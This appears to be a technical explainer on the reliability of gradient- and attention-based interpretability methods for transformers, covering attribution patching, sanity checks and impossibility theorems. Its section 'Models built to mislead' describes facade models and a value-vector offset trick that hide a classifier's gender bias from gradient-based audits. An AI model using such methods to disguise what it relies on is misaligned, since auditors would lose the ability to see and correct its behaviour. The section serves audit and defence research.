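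Curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. Averaging the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one gives the exact effect if the steps are fine enough, so error from curvature should shrink with finer steps. But on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. The error may instead come from a difference in how the estimates and the true effects were computed or averaged, so the figures of around 50% for factual questions may overstate how wrong the gradient is.

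On Pythia-410M, a reliability score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but almost two thirds of the flagged components were false positives. Correcting only the flagged components can still save a lot of computation. On GPT-2, with a lower threshold, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using 28% of the computation.

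Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with earlier repairs. GIM's estimates for the most important heads were worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is expected, because GIM estimates joint effects and the test measures individual ones. In a smaller comparison over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang's version of Kramár and colleagues' method reached 2.9% in that comparison. However, they describe their version as making the softmax linear, whereas the original computes it exactly, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

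Another way to reduce the error is to take the gradient halfway between the old activation and the new one, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) do in *Whose Effect Is It?*. For example, $x^2$ rises by 8 between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$. The slope at $x = 1$ is 2, which predicts a rise of only 4, while the slope at the midpoint is 4, which predicts the correct rise. For more complicated functions, using the midpoint removes the second-order error but not the higher-order ones. In the models they tested, the midpoint estimate was usually closer to the measured effect than the estimate from the starting point. But the method loses much of attribution patching's speed, because each component needs its own run with that component set to its midpoint.

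### How much of an effect depends on changes in attention

Replacing a token's vector can alter the output by changing how later heads distribute their attention, or by changing the content they read from the same positions.

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much the effect of patching depends on changes in attention weights. In six models with up to 1 billion parameters, they replaced the entire vector at one position and layer with the vector from a second input and measured how the output changed. They then repeated the replacement while holding every later attention weight at its original value. Summed over 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part, the effect with these weights held fixed was 90% of the effect when they could change.

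So most of the effect didn't require any change in the attention weights. This is a serious limitation for methods that look only at those weights, such as raw attention maps and rollout. The same weights can carry different content, so a map of them can't show which content was present or whether it favoured the answer.

The attention-weight gradient does better, since it contains the value vector. Gradient times attention, however, compares the present content with a vector of zeros and not with the content that would replace it. In a single layer with frozen attention weights, the effect of replacing token $j$'s content is

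$$\sum_i a_{ij}\,(g'_{ij} - g_{ij})$$

if everything after the layer is linear. Here $g'_{ij}$ is the dot product that defines the gradient, calculated with the new value vector. In the film-review example, "superb" has an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of 4, so its gradient times attention is 1.2. If a milder word with a value of 3 takes its place, the class score falls by only 0.3. The difference $g'_{ij} - g_{ij}$ is also unaffected by adding a constant to every value vector, so, like the repaired estimate for keys and queries, it doesn't depend on the convention.

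The frozen weights still carry the new content from one position to another, so the 0.90 doesn't mean that attention is unimportant. It also doesn't mean that 90% of the effect passes through value vectors, because the total includes replacements at the last position, where the model produces its answer and the new content can take effect without passing through attention again. Many of the paired inputs were also close matches, such as sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, so attention probably shifted little between them. Inputs that differ more might shift attention more.

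The result is consistent with what Kramár and colleagues found about saturated keys and queries. Patching keys or queries may sharply redirect the attention of a few heads, while most of the total effect across a model still comes from changed content.

Freezing attention made a much bigger difference when Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced only part of a vector. Researchers often train a method to find a single direction within the vector that carries some concept, and then patch only that direction. This can change the output more than replacing the whole vector. Suppose the second input changes the vector by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Replacing the whole vector changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because this leaves out the perpendicular direction, which contributes −0.21.

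Directions trained to produce the second input's answer had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Freezing attention removed 39% of their total effect and 58% of the amount by which it exceeded the whole vector's effect. For one word of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole vector moved the output by 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while the learned direction moved it by 86%. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%. The direction worked mainly by making later heads attend more to that word, which replacing the whole vector hardly did.

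Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the whole activation, so its estimate may still be correct when it is far below the effect measured by intervening on a learned direction.

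## Tests with a known answer

In some tests, the right explanation, or a property it must have, is known before anyone computes a map. Patching and deletion experiments have no such known answer, and their results depend partly on how the experimenter makes the change. Maps made from attention-weight gradients seem to depend at least partly on what a model has learned, which is a minimum requirement. But a developer can change these maps a great deal without changing the model's predictions.

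### Planted causes

One way to know the right answer is to generate the data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, simulated time series in which each variable depends on about three earlier values, then trained small transformers to forecast them. They set the causal graph but gave the transformers only the simulated values.

To recover the graph from a trained transformer, the researchers multiplied each input by a modified gradient of the forecast and averaged the absolute value of the product over many samples. For each variable, they kept the inputs with the highest averages as its causes. The graphs were about as accurate as those from specialised statistical methods, or more accurate, though some of those methods did well with fewer samples on simple linear data.

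Wang and colleagues also compared the gradient scores with interventions on the model, in which they shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the forecast. The two measures were strongly correlated on both linear and nonlinear data, and agreed more closely on the linear data. They attribute this to the model having learned the linear system more accurately. A simpler possible reason is that a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient correctly predicts the effect of a shift of any size. On nonlinear data, a shift of one standard deviation may be too large for a first-order estimate.

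This is good evidence for gradients but only indirect evidence for maps built from attention weights. The study used gradients with respect to the inputs, which include effects through keys, queries and residual connections that the attention-weight gradient leaves out. It didn't test gradient times attention. Raw attention weights revealed little about the graph in four-layer transformers and much more in one-layer ones. The scores are also averages over many samples, so they indicate which inputs matter in general, not which ones produced a particular forecast.

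A theorem in the paper explains why the method can work. If $Y$ is the next value of a variable and $X$ stands for all the earlier values, then the earlier value $X_j$ is a direct cause of $Y$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(Y \mid X)}{\partial X_j}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

The theorem assumes that every cause acts with a delay, that the model's input window is long enough to include all of them, and that no two effects cancel exactly. It also assumes that hidden variables don't create a link between $Y$ and anything that isn't its cause.

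The theorem concerns the true probability distribution $p$, so it applies to any model that learns $p$ well enough, not only to transformers. On two of three datasets based on real measurements, a plain two-layer network without attention recovered the graph better than a transformer. On the medical data, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.87 for the plain network and 0.72 for the transformer.

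### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The assumption about hidden variables matters most in practice. Suppose a fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and later brings a storm, and a model forecasts storms from barometer readings alone. Giving the model a lower reading raises the chance of a storm that it forecasts, as the gradient correctly predicts. But holding the needle at "fair" wouldn't prevent the storm, because the reading affects the forecast and not the weather.

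In the simulations, adding hidden variables led the transformers to learn spurious links, and accuracy fell as more were added. Wang and colleagues removed many of these links by passing the transformer's graph to a statistical method designed to handle hidden causes. A better gradient wouldn't have removed the spurious links, because the model did use those inputs.

For the hospital model discussed earlier, even a correct signed map could likewise show only that a medication lowers the predicted risk of returning to hospital. Doctors may prescribe that medication mainly to healthier patients, in which case stopping it might not change anyone's risk.

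A model can also ignore a real cause if another input carries the same information. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different inputs, and correct explanations of the two will disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this with a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This disagreement is a problem for someone who hopes to learn about the world from the explanations, but it isn't a fault in them if the goal is to find out what one particular model depends on.

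### Random weights and other classes

An explanation of a trained model should change if the training is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests for image classifiers on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

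Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed: its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. The Chefer methods also clip negative values, but the second one computes the ordinary gradient first and clips only the finished products, so there is no reason to assume that it fails in the same way.

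Adebayo and colleagues' result for gradient times input is more relevant to gradient times attention. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because this changed the gradient but not the image it is multiplied by. The change was clear in the signs. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once, while the correlation between absolute values stayed higher. A clipped map has no signs, so such a change would be harder to notice.

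The attention weight can play the same role as the image. Randomising only the final classifier leaves every attention weight unchanged, because the model computes them all before the classifier runs. Choosing a different class is nearly the same test, since it swaps one set of final weights for another. A rollout map doesn't change in either case.

Gradient times attention does change, but possibly less than the gradient does. Suppose that three patches have attention weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05:

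| Patch | Attention weight | Gradient, "dog" | Gradient, "cat" | Product, "dog" | Product, "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Second | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first patch has the smallest gradient for "dog" and the largest for "cat", yet the patches rank in the same order on both maps.

Two studies from 2026 ran the randomisation test on vision transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared several methods on ViT-Base, including both Chefer methods. After full randomisation, maps from one of the paper's own methods kept the most structure, with a rank correlation of 0.454 between old and new maps. All the other methods had lower correlations, but this does not show how much the Chefer maps changed.

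Even a clear pass would be weak evidence, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. In the comparison on ViT-Base, the second Chefer method scored 7.62 on a deletion test where lower is better, closer to the plain gradient's 8.08 than to the best method's 6.43.

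Failing the randomisation test isn't conclusive either. *Playing the Network Backward* measured the routes by which its own methods pass credit back through the network, and found that randomisation could change them almost completely while the maps still looked alike. This happens because a map adds up many routes, which hides the differences between them.

The other study shows how much the result depends on the measure of similarity. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, trained a very small vision transformer, with about 250,000 parameters, on seven sets of medical images. A gradient-weighted version of rollout had the best (lowest) area in the deletion test, at 0.279, compared with 0.302 for plain rollout and 0.376 for random scores. After full randomisation of the model's weights, its maps still had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 to the originals, which would suggest that the weights hardly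 mattered. But the maps matched the originals less closely when compared by their ranking of patches or the overlap between their top patches.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps like these, because two unrelated maps whose values vary by about 10% around the same average have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The maps may be this flat because the model has no classification token, so Angelakis had to average over the rows of all patches. If the method also adds the identity matrix, as rollout usually does, every patch gets the same fixed amount for keeping its own content, and that amount could be much larger than the rest. The high similarity is therefore weak evidence against the method, but Angelakis is right to be cautious about its good deletion score. The test also used only four images from each dataset.

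Researchers can randomise the input instead of the model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when an image's pixels were shuffled, even though shuffling destroys the image's content. These maps depended fairly strongly on the trained weights. A method can therefore be sensitive to a model's weights and still miss much of what is specific to the input.

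### Models built to mislead

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately made a model's gradients misleading. They trained a small second transformer, which they call a facade, to give every class about the same score but have very large gradients for words they chose. Then they merged it with a BERT classifier by placing the two side by side in every layer and adding their outputs. The merged model is the same size as an ordinary BERT-large and runs on the same code.

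A function can have a steep slope and still barely affect the output. For example, $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. If this function were added to a model's class score, it would dominate the gradient for most inputs, but it could change the predicted class only when the top scores were nearly tied.

In one version, the facade raised the score of the first word of the text, or of the question in question answering. The table gives the share of inputs for which that word got the highest score, before and after merging.

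| Task | Gradient times input, before | After | Integrated gradients, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The merged models gave the same answers as the originals on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples. Integrated gradients resisted the attack because they add up the slope along a path, so steep rises and falls cancel. But when Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases.

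They then hid a bias in a classifier trained to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies. Its training data contained few female surgeons or male physicians. The classifier's gradients rated pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more important than the average word. After it was merged with a facade that highlighted words like "the" and "of", the gradients rated pronouns 56% less important than average. Someone who checked only the gradient map would have concluded that gender hardly mattered.

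These experiments used gradients with respect to the input words. Attention-weight gradients are probably vulnerable too, in a slightly different way. The gradients in the original heads don't change, because the two parts of the merged model interact only when their outputs are added. But the facade adds its own heads, and the Chefer methods average over all heads in a layer, so large gradients in the added heads could outweigh the original ones.

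An even easier way to manipulate gradient times attention is to add a constant to all of a head's value vectors and cancel it in the output bias, as the mathematical analysis showed. This needs no training and leaves every prediction the same. In the film-review example, the gradients for "plot", "superb" and "slow" are 1, 4 and −2. A constant that raises each gradient by 100 makes them 101, 104 and 98, and multiplying by the attention weights gives 60.6, 31.2 and 9.8. The map now ranks "plot" first and is nearly proportional to the attention weights. Lowering each gradient by 100 instead makes every product negative, so clipping negative values to zero leaves the map blank.

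In a real head, the size and direction of the shift vary with the input, so a developer couldn't choose which of the two results each input gives. Subtracting each row's weighted average gradient before any clipping would undo this trick but not the facade, because the facade's gradients differ from word to word.

Someone auditing a model that another organisation built therefore has reason to investigate if a gradient map highlights a pronoun, but a map that doesn't highlight one is almost no evidence that the model ignores gender. Swapping "she" for "he" in the biographies and comparing the answers is a much safer test, because the facade barely changes the answers, so the bias still shows up in them.

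Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Methods that use only the model's outputs, such as LIME, are unaffected by false gradients, though other researchers have found separate ways to manipulate their results. An auditor could also retrain the model slightly to remove a facade, but if the map then changed, the auditor could not tell whether the facade or the retraining was the cause.

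### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Explanations can mislead even when the developer is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions about a model, such as whether raising an input raises the output.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

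$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_{\text{baseline}})]$$

Suppose a model's output is a sum of functions, one for each input. An attribution method is linear if it always gives each input in such a model the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

The problem is easy to see with a single input. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

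| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | −4 | Output falls |

Each model is linear between the points shown and continues in the same direction beyond 1. A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. B and C respond identically near the actual input but have very different scores.

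The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary over some range around its present value, with part of the baseline outside that range. And the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple function made of straight pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then for any test that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour,

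$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that a test reports the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it reports no behaviour when the model lacks it, both for the worst-case model. A test that always reports the behaviour therefore has a sensitivity of one and a specificity of zero. Flipping a coin gives the same trade-off, because its sensitivity and specificity also add up to one.

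A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, any complete and linear method gets the direction wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on eight real datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

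The theorem doesn't cover clipped gradient times attention, because that method isn't complete. As the film-review example showed, the clipped products can add up to more than the class score, and multiplying layers together moves the total further from any output. The version by Hao and colleagues integrates over the attention weights of one layer, and its scores do add up to a difference in output. If we treat those weights as the inputs, the argument probably applies to this version.

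The theorem doesn't apply to the clipped map, but the map has a similar limitation. A score of zero doesn't show whether more attention to the token would lower the class score or leave it unchanged.

The unclipped gradient does better on local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But in the example with one input, the gradient is the slope at 1 and contains no information about the output at 0, whereas a complete score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1. If 0 stands for a deleted word, the complete score therefore gives the effect of deletion exactly, though it no longer does when several words interact, as the saturated example showed earlier.

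The theorem also leaves open the possibility of answering a well-defined question by running the model. Suppose that we want to know whether an input has any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ when it moves within a range of width $\delta$, and that the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input. If the effect reaches $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it has to stay above zero over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. Trying $n$ random values in the range then finds it with probability

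$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never reports an effect that isn't there. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark and similar tolerances, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. Questions about words often need far fewer, because only a few replacements are of interest. Checking whether a verdict stays the same when "superb" is changed to "decent" takes one extra run, and removing each word of a 179-word review in turn takes 179.
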